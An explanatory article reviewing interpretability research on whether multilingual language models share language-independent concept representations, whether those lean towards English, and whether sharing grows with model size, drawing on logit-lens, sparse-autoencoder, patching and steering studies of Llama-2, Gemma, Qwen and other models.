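# Language-independent concept representations and model size

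## What is a language-independent representation, and what is said to grow?

A multilingual language model reads and writes text in many languages with a single set of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A language-independent representation is a pattern of activity inside the model that stands for the same content whichever language the text is in. Researchers also call these patterns language-agnostic, language-neutral or multilingual, and have looked for them since at least 2019. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) that the part shared between languages grows with the size of the model.

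The word "small" is "petit" in French and "小" in Chinese. A model could hold three unrelated patterns for these words, in which case what it learnt about "small" from English text, such as that its opposite is "big", would not help it with "petit". Or it could hold one pattern for smallness plus a separate marker of the language. It would then need the fact about opposites only once, and the marker would determine whether it answers "big", "grand" or "大". Real models may lie anywhere between the two. For example, English and French might share a pattern that Chinese does not.

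### What goes on inside the model

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called the latent. Some papers use "latent" for what is called a feature below. The latent passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Within a layer, an attention part moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part works on each position separately. In the largest version of Llama-2, Meta's 2023 model family, a latent has 8,192 numbers and passes through 80 layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the latent by an output matrix to get a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

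The feed-forward parts consist of neurons, small units that are more or less active on a given token. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's activity that each respond to one recognisable thing. Four tools are common in this research.

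A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In symbols, x = b + Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + ε, where x is the latent, b is a constant, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this token (zero for nearly all features), and ε is the remaining error. For "petit", researchers would hope to find one feature for smallness and another for French.

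A cross-layer transcoder is a related tool that imitates what the feed-forward parts compute. Each of its features takes its input from the latent at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the feed-forward parts of an 18-layer model with such features. With their largest dictionary, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases.

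An attribution graph is a diagram, for one prompt, of which features influenced which others and the output. The full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers prune it, typically to a tenth of its nodes. It doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one successful case, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model of October 2024, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs shared features for smallness and for "opposite", and also had features that tracked the language. When the researchers swapped the language-tracking features for those of another language, the answer changed language and was still the opposite of "small". This is very close to having one shared pattern for the concept plus a marker for the language.

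The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to a latent from a middle layer, as if it were the final one, to see which words it makes most likely. It needs no second network. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used it in *Do Llamas Work in English?* to follow Llama-2's latents from layer to layer. The method picks up only the part of a latent that bears on the next token, so it may miss much of what a middle layer holds.

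### Early work on encoder models

The idea predates today's chatbots, and most of the first evidence for it came from Multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 12-layer model that Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. mBERT is an encoder, which takes in a whole text at once and fills in hidden words, whereas Llama-2 and Claude generate text from left to right. Nothing in its training indicated which sentences were translations of each other. Still, after Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, trained it to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, it labelled them in Hindi, which uses Devanagari, with 91% accuracy. When trained on English and tested on Japanese, its accuracy was only 49%.

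The idea of a pattern plus a language marker also dates from this work. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, averaged mBERT's vectors for many sentences in one language and subtracted that average from each sentence's vector. A simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the language then fell from 92% to 29%, while the rate at which sentences matched their own translations rose from 78% to 84%. Much of the language marker was therefore a constant shift. The remaining representation was rough, though, and almost useless for judging the quality of a machine translation. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) builds on the same split, removing the language part to get predictions in other languages from the model.

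Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, reset chosen layers of mBERT to random values before training it to parse English. Resetting the lowest two layers lowered parsing scores by about 1 point on English and almost 16 on other languages, while resetting the top two made almost no difference to either. They concluded that the lower layers align the languages, and found that similarity between Russian and English was highest at layer 5. They also noted that another team, working on a different task, had found no such alignment. *What does it mean to be language-agnostic?* (2020) describes a similar shift, from separate regions for each language in the early layers to a common space in later ones.

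Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, found that a model can develop shared representations for two languages with no words in common, as long as the languages share the parameters of the upper layers. They suggested that a model saves capacity by giving texts of similar meaning similar representations. If that is right, a model with spare capacity should share less. Dufter and Schütze (2020) tested this in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*. They trained small models on English Bible text and on "Fake-English", the same text with every token renumbered, so that the grammar was identical and the vocabulary separate. They scored how well each model matched the two languages on a scale from 0 to 1. The small model scored 0.70, and one twelve times as wide scored 0.58.

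That is the opposite of what Anthropic's researchers later reported. But the training text had only about 228,000 words, and the wider model fitted it much more closely than the small one while doing worse on unseen text, which suggests memorising. I think the experiment is evidence about models too big for their data, and only weak evidence about what happens when model and data grow together.

### Three claims

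Discussions of the subject tend to run together three claims which need different evidence:

- Language-independent representations exist.
- They lie closer to English than to other languages.
- Their share grows as models get larger.

There is now good evidence that language-independent representations exist in models that generate text as well as in encoders. Brinkmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and identified the features that mattered most for recognising grammatical gender, number or tense in up to 23 languages. Of the 32 most influential features for a given concept, up to half were the same across languages. When they removed the shared features, the accuracy of the classifiers that had relied on them fell to near chance.

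A shared pattern can exist even if it carries some trace of language. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) recovered the language of a sentence at every depth of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model. They argue, correctly, that this challenges the strict division of a model into language-specific and language-agnostic layers. But the result is consistent with a shared pattern plus a language marker, since the marker ought to be recoverable.

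If the claim about English is true, the shared pattern for smallness lies nearer to the word "small" than to "petit" or "小", even when the text is French or Chinese. Wendler and colleagues concluded something like this about Llama-2, whose training text was almost 90% English. A model could lean heavily towards English or not at all, however much it shares between languages.

Only the claim that the share grows is about scale. A single model of any size is enough to settle the other two, but testing for growth requires at least two models, preferably more, that differ in size and little else. The two best-known studies with several sizes measured different things. In Llama-2, the path through English looked much the same at all three sizes, which bears on the lean towards English. Anthropic's team measured overlap between languages directly and found more of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in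 a smaller model.

### What "share" can mean

The most direct reading counts the features a model activates on a paragraph and on its translation, then divides the number active on both by the number active on either. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU. If the English and the French paragraph each activate 1,000 features and 600 are the same, the IoU is 600 out of 1,400, or 43%. Some of that overlap will have nothing to do with meaning. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two "language-agnostic" features in Llama 3.1 8B, one that is active on 88% of tokens and one that responds to headings and punctuation. Comparing the IoU with that of unrelated paragraphs, as Lindsey's team did, removes much of this problem.

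Another measure is the fraction of all the features in a tool's dictionary, the set of features it has found, that respond in several languages. This counts each feature once, whether it is rare or active on nearly every token. However, the dictionary depends partly on the researchers' choices. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 300,000 to 30 million features. Comparing two models requires a dictionary for each, and a difference between the dictionaries can easily be mistaken for a difference between the models.

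Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, count a neuron as important for a language if switching it off changes the model's output by more than a set amount on every sample sentence in that language. By "neuron" they mean a row or column of a parameter matrix, which is broader than the usual sense. Their shared neuron ratio is the number of neurons important for all the tested languages, divided by the average number per language that are important for that language but not for all. With 300 shared neurons and an average of 200 others per language, the ratio is 1.5, so it is not a percentage. The measure is strict because a neuron must be important for every tested language to count as shared. A neuron important for five of six languages is counted as "exclusive" in each of those five, and testing more languages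 can shrink the shared set but never enlarge it.

Finally, one can count the steps of a circuit, meaning the features that contributed to the output on a particular prompt. This can give a very different result from counting active features. In the "small" example, 20 of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual were active on all three prompts (74%), but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs (37%).

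### What "larger" can mean

In the narrow sense, a larger model is one with more parameters. Llama-2 comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained the three in nearly the same way, so they form a size series, which gives the cleanest kind of comparison between model sizes.

A larger model can also mean one trained on more text. When the total grows, even a language with a tiny share of it gains many tokens. Chinese made up 0.13% of Llama-2's two trillion training tokens, which is still 2.6 billion. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that the proportion of English in the training text also shaped the internal representations of retrained models.

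Differences attributed to model size are often differences between older and newer models. Chen and colleagues compare Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, three generations of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The shared neuron ratio rises with each generation, and parameter count cannot be the reason because each model has about seven billion parameters.

And sometimes it means more capable, that is, better on tests. Cause and effect are then hard to separate, since a model may do well in many languages because those languages share components. A single comparison can also mix these senses. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studies attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer, and in particular those that retrieve information from earlier in a text. All five tested languages used the same heads in 57.6% of cases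 in Qwen2.5-7B, 45.9% in Llama3.1-8B and 41.5% in Phi3.5-3B. The smallest model shares least, but the eight-billion-parameter model shares less than the seven-billion one, so sharing does not rise steadily with size here. The researchers attribute the smallest model's stronger leaning towards English to both its size and its different training recipe, and comparing three models from three families cannot separate the two effects.

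## What do the three sizes of Llama-2 show?

When Wendler and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL published their study in February 2024, many researchers and journalists assumed that a chatbot handles other languages by translating them into English, working in English and translating back. The study tested this on Llama-2, then among the largest and most widely used open model families. Meta has since released newer generations, so the study doesn't cover current models. But Llama-2 comes in three sizes trained on the same text, and much of the later research started from this study.

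### Models and prompts

The 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models have 32, 40 and 80 layers, and their latents have 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192 numbers. The largest has ten times the parameters of the smallest, but only two and a half times the layers and twice the width. English made up 89.70% of the training text. Another 8.38% was text whose language was unknown, according to *Getting More from Less* (2024), and *MEXA* (2024) notes that part of it was program code. The other identified languages together made up about 2%, with German the largest at 0.17%.

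The logit lens gives probabilities for tokens, not languages, and many tokens belong to several languages. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. The researchers therefore wrote prompts with an obvious next token that belongs to only one language. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that have their own token and an English translation that does too, and found 139, mostly nouns. They translated these words into German, French and Russian, and dropped any translation that began with the same token as the English word, such as the French "photographier", which shares "photo" with "photograph". After this and a check on the translations, 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words remained.

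The researchers used three tasks. In the translation task, the prompt gives four words with their translations and then a fifth word without one. They had 353 such prompts for translating from German, French and Russian into Chinese. In the repetition task (139 Chinese prompts), the model only has to copy a word. In the cloze task (also 139), it has to name the thing a sentence describes, such as the object people use to play soccer and basketball.

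### From "fleur" to "花"

One translation prompt gives the Chinese for the French words "vertu", "siège", "neige" and "montagne". It ends with "fleur" and an opening quotation mark, so the right next token is "花", flower. The researchers took the latent at the last position of the prompt after each layer, applied the logit lens, and read off two probabilities:

P(Chinese) = P(next token = "花" | latent after layer j)

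P(English) = P(next token = "flower" | latent after layer j)

The two probabilities need not add up to 1, since the lens also gives probability to other tokens. When a word could begin with any of several tokens (such as "f", "fl" or "flow" for "flower"), the researchers added up the probabilities of all of them.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the lens reads "flower" in intermediate layers and "花" at the end. There is no English anywhere in the prompt.

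The average over all the translation prompts follows the same course. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one has noticeable probability. Around the middle (layer 16 in the smallest model, layer 40 in the largest), the probability of the English word rises sharply and then declines. The probability of the Chinese word grows slowly, overtakes that of the English word, and jumps in the last five layers. The cloze task shows the same pattern.

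Two probabilities leave out nearly all of the vocabulary, so the researchers also mapped latents and tokens together. They defined the distance between a latent and a token as the negative logarithm of the probability that the lens gives the token. On the map for German-to-Chinese translation in the 70-billion-parameter model, English and Chinese tokens form separate clusters, and the latents pass through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one.

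In the repetition task, unlike the others, Chinese rises together with English or even faster. For the other main languages, English still comes first, but less clearly than in the other tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenisation is the reason, since all of their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. If a word has its own token, the model may be able to copy it without going through its meaning.

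### Three phases in the largest model

Because the curves looked similar at every size, the researchers analyzed just one task more closely, translation into Chinese, in the 70-billion-parameter model. They tracked two more quantities from layer to layer.

One is the entropy of the lens's probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be about 15 bits. An entropy of 1 to 2 bits corresponds to a choice among two to four equally likely tokens.

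The other is token energy, which measures how much of a latent bears on the next token at all. The lens scores a token by multiplying the latent with that token's row in the output matrix. Any part of the latent at right angles to all the rows adds nothing to any score, though later layers may still use it. For a latent h, the squared token energy is

E(h)² = [ (1/v) · ‖Ûh‖² / ‖h‖² ] / [ (1/v²) · ‖ÛÛᵀ‖² ]

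Here v is the number of tokens, and Û is the output matrix with every row scaled to length 1. The first bracket is the squared cosine of the angle between the latent and a token's row, averaged over all tokens. The second is the same average for pairs of rows, where ‖ÛÛᵀ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ÛÛᵀ. The energy is 0 for a latent at right angles to every token's row, and 1 for a latent that lies as close to the vocabulary as a typical token does. The formula gives the square of the energy, so an energy of 20% means that the latent's average squared cosine is 4% of the value for tokens.

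The two quantities and the language probabilities divide the 80 layers into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Likeliest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

In layers 41–70, the lens gives confident predictions even though the latents lie mostly outside the vocabulary's directions, because of the lengths of the vectors. In this model a latent is about 90 long and a token's row about 1.5, so a token's score is roughly 137 times the cosine of the angle between them. A token with a cosine of only 0.1 scores almost 14 points higher than a token at right angles to the latent, which makes it nearly 900,000 times as probable. A small component of the latent is therefore enough to determine the next word, which leaves the rest free to carry other information.

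Wendler and colleagues interpret the phases as follows. In the first, the model joins pieces of words and builds a representation of the input. In the second, the latent is in what they call concept space, where it represents a meaning. English words lie closer to that meaning than Chinese words because the model saw much more English in training. In the third, the model turns the meaning into a word of the target language and discards what it no longer needs, so the token energy rises.

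They therefore rejected the simple account in which the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then works from the English word. If it did, the middle latents should look much like English output tokens and have high token energy. This is a good argument against the model going through English words, but a weaker one for a space of language-independent concepts. Low token energy shows that the middle latents hold a lot besides the next word, but the researchers themselves expect that to include the context and the target language. They did not check whether a French and a German prompt with the same answer produce similar latents in the middle layers, which would directly test for a shared concept. Later studies, some of which intervened on the latents, have tested the concept-space interpretation further.

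### Why the logit lens, and what it cannot see

The tuned lens, a more refined method, already existed in 2024. It adds a small trained transformation at each layer, which adjusts the latent before the output matrix decodes it. Researchers train it to reproduce the model's final prediction. For the "fleur" prompt that prediction is "花", so the lens would learn to turn a middle latent near "flower" into "花", which would hide the detour. Wendler and colleagues preferred the untrained method for this reason.

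The logit lens also took much less compute. A tuned lens for the largest Llama-2 needs 8,192 × 8,192 numbers per layer, or more than 5 billion for all 80 layers. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues report in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) that earlier lenses had been trained only for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

Their worry about the tuned lens was justified. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same latents of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7B. The tuned lens moved probability towards the languages of the task, while the plain logit lens gave much more to English. A third method, which doesn't use the output matrix, fits one cluster of latents per language at each layer and assigns new latents to these clusters. It also found less English than the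 logit lens did. Nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is right. But it does mean that "English dominates" in layers 41–70 describes how latents relate to the output matrix, and another method may give a different answer for the same layers.

The logit lens would completely miss a language-independent feature for "flower" if the feature were at right angles to the vocabulary's output vectors, as most of a middle-layer latent is.

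The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, where latents may not yet be in a form that the output matrix can decode. The high entropy in layers 1–40 therefore doesn't show that those layers lack information about language. Martins and Dunn found such information at every depth of a much smaller Llama model.

The lens may also not be equally faithful at different model sizes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) defends it as a way to follow relative changes from layer to layer within one model. Wendler and colleagues mostly used it that way, which is safer than comparing the heights of curves from different models.

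### A pattern that persists

The researchers found the same sequence at all three sizes in almost every language they tested, with noise in the early layers, English in the middle, and the target language at the end. The only exception they name is the Chinese repetition task.

The Llama-2 study tracks the probability of a word and of its English translation, but doesn't measure how much a model shares between languages. It is therefore not evidence that language-independent representations become more common as models grow, though people sometimes cite the Llama-2 series that way. If French and Chinese shared a fifth of their features in one model and three fifths in another, both models could still produce the same probability curves, as long as the shared features leant towards English.

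The English-first pattern persisted over a tenfold increase in parameters, with the training text held fixed, and its form didn't visibly change. That counts against the idea that more parameters alone would remove the lean towards English. But the paper doesn't give a number for the strength of the lean at each size, so a moderate change could have escaped notice. The layer boundaries of the three phases come from the largest model only. For the smaller models, the paper gives plots of token energy, which the researchers describe as consistent with their theory.

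These tasks would also make it hard to detect an increase in sharing across languages with model size. The Chinese test words are common enough to have their own tokens in a vocabulary built mostly for English, and the smallest model already translates them well. If larger models do share more, the gain might appear in rarer words, longer texts or harder reasoning, which none of the three tasks tests.

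The paper also reports two checks on 7B models, a size it had already covered. Mistral-7B, from a different company, gave results consistent with Llama-2's. The other check tested Llama-2-7B on Estonian, in which only one of the 99 test words had its own token. In translation, the lens again showed English until the final layers.

In the copying task, however, Estonian overtook English in the intermediate layers, much as Chinese had. Tokenisation doesn't easily explain this, since Estonian has almost no single-token words. Perhaps the model can copy text from the prompt without relying much on its meaning, however the words are tokenised.

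The Estonian cloze task was too hard for the smallest model. It never gave the right answer after its last layer, although the lens showed a slight probability of the correct answer in English in the intermediate layers. A larger model might manage the last step into Estonian, but the paper does not report Estonian results for the larger models.

### Later tests at other sizes

Most of the later studies that reused the method compared models of about the same size. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, found the English-first pattern again in Llama 3.1-8B when it translated from English into Chinese. In Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of the smallest Llama-2 with extra training on Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers. The parameter count had hardly changed, so the difference must come mainly from the training text. In *Language Defaults Before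 Content* (2026), the probability of English function words during translation from English into Norwegian similarly rises from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then falls to 3% by layer 33. Both studies used English as the source language, so some of the English in the middle layers may come from the prompt. Wendler and colleagues had avoided this by translating from German, French and Russian.

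Lim, Aji and Cohn varied model size and found a difference. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025), they applied the logit lens to Google's Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (3, 7 and 32 billion) as the models answered multiple-choice questions in many languages. At every fourth layer, they took the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the answer choices in the prompt's language to the probability of their English translations. A value above zero means that the choices in the prompt's language are more probable.

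In the two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen model, the ratio fell below zero in the middle layers and rose again at the end, as in Llama-2. In Gemma 2 27B, the prompt's language was ahead from layer 22 onwards. Maps of the latents for 50 questions showed a similar difference between model sizes. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the languages mostly overlapped between layers 18 and 38. In the 27-billion-parameter model, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated into tight clusters. Lim and colleagues conclude that small models have to work in a shared space close to English, while large ones have enough capacity to work in a separate region for each language.

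If that is right, sharing would shrink with size, at least in the middle layers. But the probability ratio alone cannot support this conclusion, because it measures closeness to English, not sharing. Each prompt also lists the answer choices in its own language, which makes the test somewhat like the repetition task, where the English-first pattern was already weakest in Llama-2. A larger model may just be better at picking up text from the prompt. The maps are more direct evidence, though they rest on 50 questions and reduce thousands of dimensions to a picture.

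*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), which also tested Gemma-2-27B, gives further reason for caution. It examined text that models generated freely and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the latents. Gemma-2-27B went through English more than the three larger models tested, Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B. The same model thus looks strongly English with one kind of prompt and hardly English with another, and any trend with size would have to be larger than this effect of the task. The study also found that Aya-23-35B and Llama-3.1-70B seldom went through English for prepositions, determiners and similar words. The Llama-2 test words were mostly nouns, so the pattern found with them may not hold for a whole sentence.

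In *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs* (2024), Peng and Søgaard came closer to measuring sharing itself. They took 4,397 concepts with names in seven languages and recorded the vector that each model produced for each name. The models included the chat versions of all three Llama-2 sizes and models from other families. They used 3,000 of the concepts to fit a rotation W that maps another language's vectors, X, onto the English vectors, Y, by minimising ‖WX − Y‖. They then tested whether the English vector nearest to each rotated vector represented the same concept. Larger models of the same family generally did better.

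This is some evidence for growth, but in how similar the languages' representations are in shape, which is different from sharing. Two languages could occupy quite separate regions of a model and still score well, as long as the regions had the same shape. The score without rotation is closer to a measure of sharing, and it was sometimes high. In Llama-2-13B, 59% of French concepts were already nearest to their English counterparts, though about 15% of the French names are spelled the same as the English ones. Even with rotation, the same model found the right match for only about 2% of Thai concepts.

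Scores did not always rise with model size. Peng and Søgaard also tested BLOOMZ, another model family, at 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. When they took the vector from the last token of the word itself, accuracy after rotation stayed at 27% for French and fell from 11% to 7% for Romanian. When they took it from a prompt asking the model to summarise the concept in one word, accuracy rose from 45% to 54% for French and from 21% to 26% for Romanian.

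## Do models translate through English, or use concepts that lean towards it?

When Llama-2 translates "fleur" into "花", the English word "flower" appears in its middle layers. Wendler and colleagues took this as a sign of a concept that lies near English, and some other researchers agree that models use concepts common to several languages, with English words as their nearest neighbours. Others think that a model picks its words in English and then translates them. A third view is that the central language is whichever one dominated the training text, which for most models is English.

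### Which words go through English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar defend the English-first view in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. Each of the four models they tested wrote 720 sentences freely. GPT-4o then scored how well each word matched the closest English word found by the logit lens, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation). The researchers counted a word as having gone through English if it scored 4 or more, and they checked 100 of the scores by hand.

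Across all the sentences, nouns and verbs often went through English. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat with words for the water, the lake and the sun, the lens showed English versions of those nouns but not of the small words "du" and "le". In a Dutch sentence about people growing their own food, the noun "fruit", the verb "kweken" (to grow) and even the pronoun "they" went through English, but "en" (and) did not. The word "growing" appeared in the latents several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", so the model may have prepared the verb in advance.

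How often it happened varied a lot between models. Mandarin gives the cleanest comparison because none of its words are spelled like English ones, while a Dutch word such as "water" could count for either language.

| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words that went through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

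The order follows the number of training languages exactly. Schut and colleagues think size may also matter, with smaller models relying more on English because they have less room. The table gives little support for this. Aya is the second-smallest model and has the lowest figure, and Mixtral counts as smaller than Llama only because it uses a fraction of its parameters on each token.

An English word in the latents might be a by-product that the model never uses, so the researchers also intervened on the latents. They computed steering vectors, which push a model's output towards a topic when added to its latents. For the topic "love", for example, one can subtract the latent for "hate" from the latent for "love":

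v = h(love) − h(hate)

The researchers then replaced the latent h at some layer with h + γv, where γ sets the strength of the push. They did this for 72 words, using open-ended prompts such as "They adopted a", which could end with "animal" or "daughter". A second vector pushed the model towards the desired output language. They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and didn't collapse into stuttering.

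Vectors made from English sentences worked best, even better than vectors made from the language the model had to write in. Schut and colleagues argue that if the concept space were universal, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

This is good evidence that English has a special position in these models, but it doesn't show that they go through English words to reach the output. Even if the concept were shared, an English vector could be a more accurate estimate of it, since the models saw far more English in training. Tokenisation may also help English, because words split into more tokens may give noisier vectors. In Llama-3.1-70B, the English test words average 1.4 tokens, and the French, German and Dutch ones slightly more than 2. The vectors for the same topic were still similar across languages, with a cosine of about 0.8.

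Two further tests used facts about capital cities. In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the vectors of the subject, here the country, until the model no longer gives the right answer. They then restore the original vectors one position and layer at a time to see where the answer returns. It returned at similar layers in English, German, Dutch and French. This shows where the model handles the facts, but two languages could still store different vectors in the same layer.

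In the other, more informative test, the researchers mixed the latent for "The capital of Canada" with the latent for its Dutch equivalent, in proportions from all English to all Dutch. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages, and only the language of the answer changed. A half-and-half mixture should have been useless if the models represented the fact in unrelated forms in the two languages. Schut and colleagues conclude that a fact probably has a common representation across languages, and add that the models were most likely to answer in English. So their own evidence supports shared content alongside an English bias.

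### Moving a latent from one prompt to another

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether a model represents a concept separately from the language it is expressed in. The paper used activation patching, which copies a latent from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. If the output changes, the copied latent carried something that the model uses.

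In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B processes two translation prompts, each with five worked examples. The source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book". The target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Both end with an opening quotation mark, so the next token should begin the translated word. The researchers take the latent at the last position of the source prompt after a given layer, insert it at the last position of the target prompt after the same layer, and let the target run continue. They repeat this for each of the 32 layers, with 200 pairs of prompts.

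| Layer at which they moved the latent | What the model then writes |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" (lemon, in Chinese) |
| 12–16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) |
| 17–31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) |

Moving the latent has no effect up to layer 11, so it doesn't yet hold anything specific to the translation. From layer 12 it carries the output language but not the word to translate, so the model switches to Italian and still takes the word from the target prompt. From about layer 17 the latent carries both the language and the word. The model therefore determines the output language before the concept.

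Dumas and colleagues saw two explanations for this. Under the first, which they call H1, the model represents concept and language independently, for example as a shared pattern plus a language marker:

z(book, German) = z(book) + z(German)

Under H2, concept and language are entangled. The model has German and French vectors for "book" with no common part that it can use, so it needs a separate way of translating for every pair of languages.

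Both explanations fit the table and a second experiment, in which the researchers moved the latent from the last token of the German word for "book" to the last token of the French word for "lemon", at a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote "book" in Chinese. Either a general concept or a German-specific one could produce this.

To separate H1 from H2, they replaced the single source prompt with five. The five prompts contain the same concept as a German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian word, and ask for translations into five different languages. The researchers averaged the five latents and put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt. If H1 is right, the average is

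z(book) + the mean of the five language parts

and the concept survives intact. If H2 is right, the average is a blend of five language-specific vectors, which no language-pair translation can handle well, and the probability of the right Chinese word should fall.

Averaging over prompts from different languages improved the result. Averaging over five prompts from the same pair of languages, with different worked examples, did not, so the improvement came from mixing languages. The researchers compare this to a majority vote, in which each language contributes some evidence about the concept and the errors cancel out.

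This result is weaker because Chinese is both the output language and one of the five input languages. One fifth of the average therefore comes from the word the model has to write, and a model with entangled representations might have picked it out. A later experiment in the same paper mostly answers this objection. The researchers averaged latents for a word in several languages, none of them English, and put the average into an English prompt that asks for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when given the English word, or slightly closer.

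The averaging result also held in Llama-2-70B and in models from four other families, including Llama 3. Language-independent concepts therefore exist in both the smallest and largest Llama-2 models. The experiment shows that a model can use such concepts but doesn't measure how much of its processing relies on them, so it can't show whether larger models share more across languages. The test words were also simple, mostly names of things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't study words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no ready equivalent in most languages.

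The main experiments contained no English prompts, so they don't show a lean towards English either. The shared-concept view still relies mainly on the logit lens for evidence of that lean.

### One hub for languages, sums and pictures

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two parts and extends them beyond language. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a region of the temporal lobe combines information from sight, hearing and the other senses. For language models, the hypothesis is that inputs with the same meaning end up close together in the middle layers, in a shared region near words of the dominant training language.

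To test the first part, they compared the latents of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations. Any two latents in the same layer may point in roughly the same direction, so they subtracted the average similarity of sentences that don't match. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

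The second part of the study tested Llama-3 on the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia texts. From layer 17 to layer 31, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word. These are ordinary texts, so the English-first pattern isn't limited to Wendler's word lists. The 70-billion-parameter models behaved much like the smaller ones.

Tests with arithmetic, code, images and sound gave similar results. For example, "5+3" and "two plus six" have more similar latents than expressions with different values. To check that the models use this common region, the researchers gave them sums written in digits, such as "4=1+3", and at the plus sign used a push made from English words to move the latents from "three" towards "two". At a high enough strength, the models wrote "2" instead of "3" in more than 90% of cases and then added "+1", which makes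 the sum correct again.

Wu's team also steered the mood of Spanish and Chinese texts, using vectors made from the difference between "Good" and "Bad" or between the equivalent words in the text's language. English vectors worked about as well as those from the text's own language, but not clearly better, whereas Schut and colleagues found an advantage for English. The tasks may explain the difference, because a positive mood can be expressed in many ways, while Schut's models had to produce one particular word. The models also differed, since Wu's team steered Llama-2 and Llama-3 and Schut's team used models with at least 27 billion parameters. English vectors may therefore have an advantage only in certain tasks or models, so that advantage is weak evidence against shared concepts in general.

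### When the dominant language is not English

Wu and colleagues also tested Baichuan-2, whose training text was mostly Chinese, and found the reverse pattern. When it processes English text, its middle layers are closer to Chinese, and only the final layers are closer to English. BLOOM's training text was spread fairly evenly over many languages, and no language clearly dominates its middle layers. The tokens nearest to its middle latents are mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. But its middle-layer latents for a sentence and its translation are similar, as in the other models. So a model can share representations between languages without leaning strongly towards any one of them.

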